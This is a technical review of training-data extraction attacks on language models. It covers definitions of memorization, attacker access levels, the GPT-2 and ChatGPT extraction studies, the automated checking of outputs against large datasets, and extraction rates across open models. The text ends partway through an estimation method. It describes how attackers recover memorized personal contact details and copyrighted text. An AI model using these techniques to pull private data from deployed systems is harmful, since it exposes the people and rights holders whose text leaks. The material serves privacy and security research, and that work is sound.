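# Extracting training data from deployed language models, with and without access to the weights

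## Memorized text, extraction, and what an attacker can reach

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It is trained on an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from the public web, and it retains some of that writing word for word. Training data extraction means recovering this memorized text. The text may be harmless, such as a software licence that appears on thousands of pages, or it may be a private person's telephone number or a copyrighted newspaper article. Interest in extraction grew after Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than ten thousand pieces of training text from OpenAI's ChatGPT for about $200 in usage fees.

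### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright law, give the example of a model trained on fairy tales: after "once upon a", the most probable next token is "time". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

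Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the training passages as probable as possible. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models mostly learn general patterns instead, but nothing in the training objective discourages exact copying.

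The model supplies only a probability for each possible next token, so a separate procedure has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers vary. In both cases the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Sampling is more common in practice, and it complicates the study of extraction because one attempt can miss a passage that a later one would produce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count how many attempts an ordinary user would need. If a prompt produces a passage with probability q on one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A passage with a one per cent chance per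 attempt has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred attempts.

The first stage of training yields a base model, which only continues text. If it is given the opening of a news story, it writes more of the story. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, behave as a chat assistant and refuse some requests. The result is an aligned model, which tends to treat the same opening as a message to answer. A production model is the version the public uses, together with its usage rules and any input or output filters. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) describes a hope in the field that alignment would reduce the risk of extraction, but the ChatGPT result is evidence against this.

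### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a piece of training text if its weights encode that text, whether or not anyone ever prompts the model for it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most models do not memorize most books. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to extract the whole book almost verbatim.

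Extraction means getting a model to output memorized text, word for word or nearly so. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write out one person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number, all correct. Models can also output memorized text when nobody is trying to extract it. The same team found a memorized passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do.

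Some people reject the idea that the text is in the model at all. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over reproduced articles, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that a toothpick also contains the newspaper's lead story, provided one measures it in exactly the right way. On this view the prompt does the copying. The objection has some force against very specific prompts, since a model will repeat almost any sentence that a user asks it to repeat. It fails against an experiment by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They took passages from The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text, and gave the same openings to two models of similar size. GPT-Neo, whose developers had trained it on The Pile, completed 40 per cent of the passages exactly. GPT-2, whose training set was a different collection of web pages, managed about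 6 per cent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. The prompts were identical, so the difference has to lie in the weights. (The test set deliberately favoured passages that occur many times in The Pile, and 40 per cent is not the rate for the collection as a whole.)

Membership inference is a more modest aim than extraction. The attacker already has a text and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a copyright holder who suspects that a developer used a protected work. The usual clue is that a model gives unusually high probability to text from its training set. This clue is weak for large models, which *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes to the size of the training sets and the close resemblance between the texts inside and outside them. Membership inference is still useful for extraction, because an attacker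 who has generated a lot of text has to decide which parts of it are training data.

### Two definitions of memorized text

Nasr and colleagues introduced two similar-looking definitions that measure different things. X is the training set, and Gen(p) is the text the model produces from a prompt p.

- **Extractable memorization.** A passage x from X is extractable if an attacker without access to X can construct some prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
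- **Discoverable memorization.** Suppose X contains the passage p‖x, that is, a prefix p followed directly by x. Then x is discoverable if Gen(p) = x.

Suppose the training set contains the line "My phone number is 555-6789", an example from the 2022 study. If the model completes the first four words with "555-6789", the number is discoverable. It is also extractable, because a stranger could easily think to type those four words. A passage that the model outputs only when given several hundred exact words from an obscure document is also discoverable, but a stranger is unlikely to find that prompt.

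The definitions also call for different experiments. A researcher who has the training set can test discoverability by splitting passages in two, prompting the model with the first part, and checking whether it produces the second. Tests of extractability depend on the attacker's ingenuity, so a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. Researchers have generally treated the amount of discoverable text as an upper limit on what attacks could recover. This is a sensible working assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to hold, since an unusual prompt might elicit a passage that its true prefix does not. Both definitions require an exact match, which makes it feasible to search very large datasets but excludes copies with even one word changed.

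### What the attacker can reach

How much an attacker can do depends first on what the provider of the model hands over.

| Access | What the attacker gets | What the attacker can compute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to any prompt | How often a reply recurs over many attempts; whether it matches text found elsewhere | Black-box |
| Text with token probabilities | Replies, plus the probabilities of some or all possible next tokens | How probable the model makes a passage, and how this compares with another model's figure; some details of the model's design | Grey-box |
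| Fine-tuning service | Use of a copy that the provider has trained further on the attacker's examples | How the replies change after training of the attacker's choosing | Grey-box |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Any probability, gradient or internal state; the effect of any further training | White-box |

An attacker who sees only text can estimate an output's probability only by repeating the query and counting how often that output appears. An attacker with access to token probabilities can read them directly, though the list is often incomplete. Some providers return only the few most probable tokens, and *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on comparing models before and after fine-tuning, notes that the cut-off varies by provider. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker who can read the raw scores behind the probabilities can also reconstruct the model's final layer, up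 to a rotation.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When a provider sells it as a service, the customer uploads examples and the weights stay on the provider's servers. The customer can alter the model's behaviour but doesn't necessarily see more than other users do, because the service may still return only text. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune and query the model without filters or query limits, and can also compute gradients, which measure how the model's error on a passage would change if each weight moved slightly.

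An attacker's knowledge of the training data is separate from their access to the model. A newspaper has the exact text of its own archive but may be able to reach the model only through a chat window. The *Times* prompted ChatGPT with openings of its own articles that ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs. Someone who downloads a model has all the weights but may know only that the training text came from the web. Other attackers fall in between because they know a little about one document, such as the name of a patient whose medical record they want. Wang and colleagues simulate them by giving the attacker two, four or eight tokens, and compare them with an attacker who has 50.

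Knowing more of the text that precedes a passage can greatly increase how much an attacker recovers. In the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, and recovered 33 per cent of their test passages when they supplied 50 tokens of the preceding text and 65 per cent when they supplied 450. For some texts a few words suffice, as the Harry Potter result shows.

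### Conflicting labels

Papers define "black-box" and related terms differently, and they disagree mainly about probabilities. Carlini and colleagues in 2020 described their attacker as having black-box access even though the attacker could compute the probability of any sequence, and *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) also counts next-token probabilities as black-box. *Pandora's White-Box* treats the model's loss on a passage, a single number that summarizes the token probabilities, as black-box information, but treats the raw scores for individual tokens as grey-box.

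The classification of fine-tuning has also changed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists it under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, places fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and reserves the white-box label for access that also lets outsiders change the loss function.

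Other writers also base the label on what the attacker knows about the data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) assumes a white-box attacker has the training data as well as the model, so someone with only the weights counts as grey-box. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the grey-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and has a set of similar data, but receives no extra output from the model.

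From here on, this report uses the labels in the table. Black-box access means the attacker can send prompts and read the generated text, grey-box access means they can also see token probabilities or use a fine-tuning service, and white-box access means they have the weights. Where it matters, the report states separately what the attacker knows about the training data. Under these definitions, the 2020 attack on GPT-2 was grey-box.

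### From GPT-2 to the puzzle of 2023

Before that attack, many researchers assumed that large models hardly memorized anything. They associated memorization with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training text than on new text, and GPT-2's error was only about 10 per cent lower on its training text. Carlini and colleagues objected that a model could have a small average difference and still have memorized particular passages. They chose GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had published the model but not its 40 gigabytes of training text, so they could not accidentally use that text to help the attack.

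They first generated 600,000 samples in three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness at the start, and from snippets of five to ten tokens taken from web pages. Then they had to guess which samples were training text. The obvious test is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a passage on average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

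Low perplexity alone was a poor sign of memorization, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to a phrase repeated over and over. For samples generated from an empty prompt, at most 9 of every 100 candidates chosen this way were memorized. It worked better to compare GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure, such as a smaller model's perplexity or the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. If zlib cannot shrink a passage much but GPT-2 gives it high probability, the passage was probably in GPT-2's training data.

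The team applied six such rankings to each of the three sets and picked 100 samples from each combination, 1,800 in all. For each sample, one of four authors searched the web by hand, and OpenAI then checked the samples against the real training set. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages, a third of the candidates. In the best combination, web snippets ranked with zlib, 67 per cent of the samples were memorized. Contact details appeared in 32 of the passages, and half of those passages contained the details of private individuals.

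This was a tiny share of GPT-2's training data. The 2022 study put it at 0.00000015 per cent and the 2023 study at about 0.00001 per cent. These estimates differ widely, and the count of roughly 600 is more reliable.

Researchers who prompted models with true prefixes got very different results. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues drew a random sample from The Pile, this time without favouring repeated passages, and gave GPT-J all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. GPT-J completed 7 per cent of the 1,000-token passages exactly, compared with 2 per cent for the largest GPT-2. From their combined results, they estimated that GPT-J had memorized at least 1 per cent of The Pile, which would be about eight gigabytes of text. Other studies also arrived at roughly 1 per cent for many models.

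Even on the more generous estimate for GPT-2, the two results differ by a factor of about 100,000. GPT-J is four times the size of GPT-2, but size cannot explain the gap, because in the 2022 study larger models memorized only two to five times as much as smaller ones of the same family.

Nasr and colleagues saw two possible explanations. One was that true prefixes extract far more text than any prompt an outsider could invent, which would put most memorized text out of reach of anyone who did not already have part of it. The other, which later proved mostly correct, was that existing attacks had been producing large amounts of training text that researchers could not recognize. The GPT-2 experiment could not settle the question because only 1,800 of its 600,000 samples had been checked.

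## How researchers check that an output is training data

Checking was the bottleneck in the GPT-2 experiment, because someone had to search the web by hand for every candidate. Nasr and colleagues automated this step. They started with models whose developers had published the training set, prompted each one with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, and used a program to search the training set for the outputs. They counted an output as extracted if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training set and the shared text wasn't trivially repetitive. They used the training set only to check the outputs, not to choose the prompts, so an outsider could have carried out the same attack.

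Researchers generated at least a billion tokens from each model, and the largest training sets contain trillions, so scanning the whole training set for each output would take far too long.

### Searching terabytes of text

The team used a suffix array, an index that speeds up searching in much the same way that alphabetical order does in a dictionary. A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, one for each starting position from 0 to 5, and its suffix array lists those positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes:

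| Place in the list | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 3 | ana |
| 3 | 1 | anana |
| 4 | 0 | banana |
| 5 | 4 | na |
| 6 | 2 | nana |

The computer stores only the starting positions and reads the suffixes from the original text when it needs them.

The ordering helps because any string that occurs in a text is the beginning of one of its suffixes. To find "nan", the program starts near the middle of the list, at "anana". Since "nan" comes later alphabetically, the program can ignore the first three entries. The middle one of the remaining three is "na", which also comes before "nan". The third comparison is with the only entry left, "nana", which begins with "nan", so the string occurs at position 2.

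Binary search halves the list with each comparison, so doubling the length of the text adds only one comparison, and a text with a trillion positions needs about 40. To search a whole dataset, Nasr and colleagues joined all its documents into one long string and indexed that. The index takes a lot of storage because it needs an entry for every position in the text. Later tools have made such searches almost instant. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes suffix arrays that cover five trillion tokens in total. Counting how often a phrase occurs in one of the datasets, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

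### Why 50 tokens

An output can match the training set by coincidence, because fluent English is full of phrases that other people have used. One ChatGPT output in the 2023 experiment included "I mean, it was dark, but", a ten-token phrase that also occurs in a public training set. Nasr and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had copied it.

To find out how long an accidental match can be, the team examined news articles that must have been written after RedPajama, one of the largest public training sets at the time, was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, which are actual copies, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they doubled this figure and set the minimum at 50 tokens, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Trying other minimums, such as 40 and 100 tokens, changed how much text counted as memorized but not which models had memorized more than others.

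The usual minimum length for a match is now 50 tokens. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) defends this minimum against a study that counted matches of only five words. The rule can miss short items such as telephone numbers and email addresses, which count only if the model also reproduces enough of the surrounding text to reach 50 tokens.

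A long match doesn't by itself show that a model memorized the text. A list of the numbers from 1 to 100 is longer than 50 tokens and appears on many web pages, but a capable model can write it without having memorized any of them. The team therefore also required high entropy, meaning that the text must be hard to predict from its own patterns, which rules out number lists, repeated spaces and similar material.

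### When the training set is secret

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers cannot search it for a model's output. Nasr and colleagues built a substitute, the auxiliary dataset, by combining four public collections that other developers had assembled for training language models.

| Collection | Size in the auxiliary dataset | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 400 GB | Wikipedia, code, web pages and other sources |
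| RefinedWeb | 1,080 GB | Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web |
| RedPajama | 2,240 GB | A mixture intended to reproduce the training data of Meta's LLaMA |
| Dolma | 5,600 GB | Mostly Common Crawl pages, with code and scientific papers |

Some of these sizes are smaller than the originals because the team first converted the text to tokens and removed duplicate documents. The total was about nine terabytes, and the suffix array took up another 45. No single machine could hold that in memory, so the team split the index into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one rented machine with 176 processor cores. Moving data to and from disk took more than half of that time.

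A match with a web page shows only that the text was on the public web, not that it was in the model's training set. But a model is very unlikely to output 50 unpredictable tokens that match a web page unless that page, or a copy of it, was in its training data. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat a match as evidence of memorization, with a very low rate of false positives.

The check often misses memorized text. If a model reproduces text from a licensed archive or a page that none of the four collections includes, the program finds no match and doesn't count the output. The result is therefore a lower bound on how much memorized text the model has produced. Models are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, and such text is also more likely to appear in the auxiliary dataset, which limits the shortfall.

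To estimate how many matches they were missing, the team searched only a random 200-gigabyte sample of the auxiliary dataset and found slightly under 20 per cent of the ChatGPT matches that the whole dataset had produced. By extending the trend, they estimated that doubling the dataset would add about another 20 per cent, and concluded that its nine terabytes were nearly enough. This estimate assumes that any new text would resemble the text they already had. The contents of a collection mattered as well as its size, since the team found fewer matches in RefinedWeb than in The Pile, which is less than half as large.

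A manual check suggests that the shortfall was larger. The researchers took 494 ChatGPT outputs, split them into 50-token pieces and searched for each piece on Google. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, compared with 70 in the auxiliary dataset. Part of the difference arose because a person could accept a nearly identical passage, whereas the program required exact 50-token matches covering at least 80 per cent of the output. Even so, the automatic count may have missed half or more of the training text in ChatGPT's output.

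### Ranking outputs without a corpus

Researchers use the auxiliary dataset to measure extraction, but an attacker may not have one. The dataset also can't confirm the most sensitive kind of text, which isn't on the public web. In either case, the attacker has to guess which of many outputs are training data.

Nasr and colleagues tested the ranking that had worked best on GPT-2, which compares the model's perplexity with the size of the text after zlib compression:

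score(x) = perplexity of x ÷ zlib size of x

A low score suggests memorization, because the model predicts the text easily even though zlib can't shrink it much. With the strictest cut-off, just over 30 per cent of the selected ChatGPT outputs turned up in a web search and 15 per cent matched the auxiliary dataset exactly. Precision stayed about level as the team loosened the cut-off to a score of 1.5, then dropped considerably. On these figures, choosing the lowest scores was not much better than choosing at random, since 30 per cent of all 494 outputs had turned up on the web, although the paper calls the precision high. The drop beyond 1.5 does suggest that an attacker could safely discard the outputs with the highest scores. The same ranking had reached 67 per cent precision on GPT-2. Some of the apparent failures may be training text that no search engine had indexed.

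Calculating perplexity requires token probabilities, which many chat services do not supply. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only the model's replies. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a passage, asks for many continuations, and measures how closely they resemble the real one. The resemblance should be closer if the passage was in the training set.

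### Why a match needs a comparison

Even a long and unpredictable match doesn't show that a model memorized the text if the prompt contained it. In Cooper's example, someone gives a chatbot the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks it to repeat it, which it will do whether or not it has memorized the book. Taken literally, the 2023 definition of extractable memorization would count this as extraction, since it puts no limit on the wording of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues had noticed the same loophole in 2020 and avoided it by using only short prompts.

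In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from entries that appeared after the data was collected. It repeated 70.1 per cent of the first group exactly and 70.6 per cent of the second. A researcher who tested only the first group could have reported an extraction rate of 70 per cent, which would not have been evidence of memorization.

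A test can wrongly suggest that a model has memorized a sentence, and the error can be hard to spot. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorized a sentence if some prompt shorter than the sentence makes the model produce it. A computer searches for the prompt, which usually looks like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version of this test to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found a 14-token prompt that produced a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words of the remark. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing this test isn't enough to show it.

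In both cases the remedy is a matched comparison, in which the researcher runs the same procedure on similar text that was not in the model's training data. Any success on that text must come from something other than memorization, such as copying the prompt or the ordinary predictability of the text. Earlier studies often included such a comparison as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues use it to set the threshold for claiming that a model has memorized something.

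### The conformal test

Researchers can use a conformal test, a statistical test that relies only on how results rank against each other. They choose a candidate passage to test and collect, as controls, N similar passages that the model can't have seen. If the candidate is a Wikipedia passage written before data collection ended, the controls might be Wikipedia passages written afterwards. The researchers also set an acceptable false-positive rate, α, before running the test.

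Every passage then gets a score for how readily the model produces it, usually the probability that the model generates it from a given prompt. The p-value of the candidate s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) ÷ (N + 1)

If p(s) is no greater than α, the researcher concludes that the model memorized the candidate.

With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, a candidate passes if no more than four controls score at least as high as it does. Four such controls give a p-value of (1 + 4) ÷ 100, or 0.05, and a fifth would raise it to 0.06. The candidate therefore has to score higher than the fifth-highest control, and a tie isn't enough. The lowest possible p-value with 99 controls is 0.01, so a researcher who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 controls.

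If the model never saw the candidate, and the researcher chose it in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 100. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 per cent, whatever the scores look like. Researchers also need no special rule for "repeat after me" prompts, because these raise the scores of the controls as much as that of the candidate.

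A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized, because a different prompt might have produced it. The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages at 5 per cent should expect about 50 false alarms. The rate is also an average over the sets of controls that the researcher might have drawn, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher than the target. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 per cent, the true rate is no more than 0.18 per cent for 95 per cent of sets.

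The controls are the weakest point. If they are less predictable than the candidate for some reason other than memorization, the threshold will be too low and false positives will exceed the intended rate. Some texts have no good controls at all. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which are almost certainly in the training data of most models. Their author is dead, so there will be no new stories to use as controls. A researcher can compare them with other detective fiction, but this supports a weaker conclusion.

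Controls can also contain training text by accident, since a new Wikipedia entry may reuse old sentences. This makes the test too strict. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among 5,000 controls. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent at the lowest false-positive rate the sample allowed, about 0.02 per cent.

### Testing the 50-token rule

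Cooper and colleagues then applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training set and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding exactly reproduced the next 10 or the next 50.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from unseen passages | Floor as a share of the training rate |
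|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

For matches of 10 tokens, the model's match rate on text it has never seen is roughly a quarter of its rate on training text. At 50 tokens, the rate on unseen text falls to 0.04 per cent. Even that is too high, because it comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain text from before the cut-off. When only one token had to match, the model predicted it correctly for 65 per cent of the training passages and 58 per cent of the unseen ones, so a match that short is almost no evidence of memorization.

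Testing 50 tokens instead of 10 can let researchers show memorization in more passages, even though the raw rate under greedy decoding falls from 7.54 to 0.74 per cent. Cooper and colleagues found this by using exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding. They set the false-positive rate at about 0.1 per cent for both lengths. Unseen 10-token continuations are often so predictable that a candidate needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, while about 0.000009 was enough for 50 tokens. Thresholds for whole books can be far lower still. After subtracting the expected false positives, they could show memorization in 2.64 per cent of the passages at 50 tokens and 1.06 per cent at 10.

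These results support the 2023 rule, although the two experiments differ. Cooper and colleagues supplied the true preceding text and looked for one particular continuation. Nasr and colleagues let the model write freely and accepted a match anywhere in terabytes of text, which allows many more chances for a coincidental match. The main evidence about such coincidences is still Nasr and colleagues' own check of later news articles. Wikipedia is also only one kind of writing, and a 50-token stretch of a standard contract may be much easier to guess. But the 2023 attack on open models used prompts of only five tokens, too short to supply a 50-token match. It is safer to repeat the comparison for a new kind of prompt or text, and Cooper and colleagues want to make the comparison part of the definition of extractable memorization.

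### Copies and near-copies

Another challenge is evidence that models can complete text that their developers removed from the training set. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, prompted the model with the first 25, and recorded when it wrote the other 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those completed sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

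Some of the surviving sequences were easy to predict, such as counting patterns. Others had near-duplicates in the training data that differed by a few tokens, so the exact-match filter had missed them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted passages that partly overlapped with a sequence, the share of sequences the new model could complete fell to about 1 per cent. They also showed that someone who knows a text can build a dataset that contains no long run of it, and a model trained on that dataset can still reproduce the text, but this takes deliberate effort.

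Liu and colleagues conclude that exact overlap is a poor definition of what was in a training set. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate is training data for all practical purposes, because the model was trained on its content, and that completing it is therefore ordinary memorization. They disagree mostly about what it means for a text to be "in" a training set. The experiment does little to undermine a 50-token match as evidence that the model was trained on the text in some form, especially since its completions were only 25 tokens long. It does weaken the match as evidence of where the text came from. A news article that dozens of other sites have copied could have reached the model through any of them, even if the developer had excluded the newspaper's own website.

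## Extraction from open models by sampling, and how much remains to be found

Once they could check outputs automatically, Nasr and colleagues repeated the 2020 attack on a much larger scale. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and prompted each model with random five-token strings from it to vary the outputs. After each model had generated a billion tokens, they searched the output for 50-token matches. The attack is untargeted, meaning that the attacker isn't looking for a particular document.

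The attack uses only the generated text, so black-box access is enough. The team ran it on 18 models, nine with public training sets and nine with secret ones, and checked the outputs of the second group against the auxiliary dataset. Anyone can download 17 of the models, which made it affordable to generate so much text. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation, which the public could use only through a paid service. A billion tokens from it would have cost $2,000, so the team generated much less and extrapolated.

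### What the models produced

The table gives the results for 15 of the models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. GPT-Neo 6B is the study's name for GPT-J.

| Model | Training set | Share of output memorized | Different 50-token strings | Extrapolated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | Public | 0.772% | 1,596,928 | 7,234,680 |
| RedPajama 7B | Public | 1.438% | 2,899,995 | 11,329,930 |
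| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Public | 0.160% | 365,479 | 2,107,541 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | Public | 0.220% | 591,475 | 3,564,957 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Public | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Public | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | Secret | 0.135% | 165,628 | 692,314 |
| OPT 1.3B | Secret | 0.031% | 38,941 | 235,046 |
| OPT 6.7B | Secret | 0.094% | 108,787 | 577,240 |
| LLaMA 7B | Secret | 0.294% | 627,719 | 3,268,309 |
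| LLaMA 65B | Secret | 0.789% | 2,934,762 | 16,716,980 |
| Mistral 7B | Secret | 0.515% | 1,322,674 | 7,724,346 |
| Falcon 7B | Secret | 0.069% | 101,585 | 606,316 |
| Falcon 40B | Secret | 0.122% | 199,520 | 1,287,433 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Secret | 0.852% | not given | 1,789,254 |

Every model reproduced some training text. GPT-2 alone produced 165,628 different 50-token strings, whereas the 2020 study had confirmed 604 memorized passages. The strings overlap, so this comparison exaggerates the improvement. A memorized passage of 60 tokens contains 11 different 50-token strings. GPT-Neo 6B's 591,475 strings came from about 2.2 million memorized tokens, which would make only 44,000 strings without overlap. The counts are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many documents leaked.

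Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are similar in size and accuracy, but Mistral produced 13 times as many strings. (The paper's discussion of this result swaps the two models' names.) Part of the difference could arise if the auxiliary dataset resembles Mistral's training set more than Falcon's, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that this could explain so large a gap. This explanation is especially unlikely because the auxiliary dataset includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data.

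### Larger models and repeated text

Within each family in the table, the larger model produced more strings. The paper reports that larger models with secret training sets had on average five times as much extractable text as smaller ones, but only the LLaMA pair shows a difference that large. The factor is between two and three for Falcon and OPT, and less than two for the families with public training sets. In a later test on Llama 2, using only 1,000 completions per model, Nasr and colleagues found that memorized text made up 0.7 per cent of the output of the 7B base model, 1.4 per cent for 13B and 4.11 per cent for 70B.

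One reason may be that larger models forget less. During training, each new batch of text changes the weights slightly and can erase something the model learned earlier. Weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights a little during training, can do the same. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) measured these effects in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and found that both were weaker in larger models. In the largest ones, weight decay slightly favoured memorization.

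Size is a poor guide to how much a model memorizes when the models come from different developers or generations. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found only marginal differences between its 4B, 12B and 27B models, all of which memorized much less than earlier Gemma models. Google's report on a related model, *VaultGemma* (2025), attributes the decline across generations to changes in architecture and training method. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues found in their study of books that Meta's later Llama models generally memorized more than earlier ones of similar size. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B memorized more than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which did better on standard tests. Nasr and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between a model's test scores and the number of strings they could extract from it.

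The amount of training matters too. Each model size has an amount of training text that makes the best use of the available computing power. Developers often go well beyond it, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. Meta did this with LLaMA, but gave OPT, an earlier family, comparatively little training. LLaMA 7B produced almost six times as many strings as OPT 6.7B, although their training data also differed.

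Nasr and colleagues tested the effect more directly on models with 2.8 and 4.2 billion weights that other researchers had trained on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. Each model had an amount of training suited to its size, so models with smaller subsets went through the same text more often, up to 44 times. The share of the subset they could extract rose with the number of passes and was similar for both model sizes. Because the experiment varied repetition and held the total amount of training fixed, it provides little evidence about longer training on fresh text.

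Adding fresh text may reduce how much a model memorizes of any one document. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total amount a model memorizes levels off near a fixed capacity. Once a model reaches that limit, a larger training set leaves less room for each document. But good text is scarce, so developers who want to train for longer tend to reuse what they have.

Repetition in the training data also has a large effect on extraction. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave recent open models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they wrote the next 50 tokens correctly. Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, did so in 0.9 per cent of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data and in 48.5 per cent when it occurred at least ten times, though only 26 passages were repeated that often. For OLMo 3, which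 had 211 such passages, the rate rose from 0.2 to 2.8 per cent.

### Why the leakage rate isn't the total

The share of output that is memorized measures how often a model leaks, not how much it could leak. A model that wrote the same software licence a thousand times would have a high leakage rate but reveal only one document. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), mentions product descriptions and code snippets that appeared repeatedly in the outputs. RedPajama 7B's leakage rate was nearly twice that of LLaMA 65B, yet LLaMA produced a slightly larger number of distinct memorized strings.

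Counting different strings doesn't solve the problem either, because the count depends on when the researcher stops. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced 811,384 strings and GPT-Neo 6B had produced 591,475. When Nasr and colleagues kept sampling from both models, new strings from Pythia came more slowly beyond about 60 billion tokens, and GPT-Neo 6B overtook it. Anyone who had stopped at a billion tokens would have concluded that the smaller model had memorized more.

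Pythia had been ahead only because it produced memorized text more often than GPT-Neo 6B. That rate stays the same however long a model runs and has no effect on the eventual total. The share of memorized text that is new, however, falls as the researcher's collection grows. When the team compared the two models after equal amounts of memorized output, GPT-Neo 6B had produced more distinct strings at every point.

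### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

No one can run a model forever, so the total has to be estimated from a sample. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. In the method called mark-and-recapture, they catch and mark N fish, release them, and later catch K fish, of which L turn out to have marks. The estimated population is

N × K ÷ L

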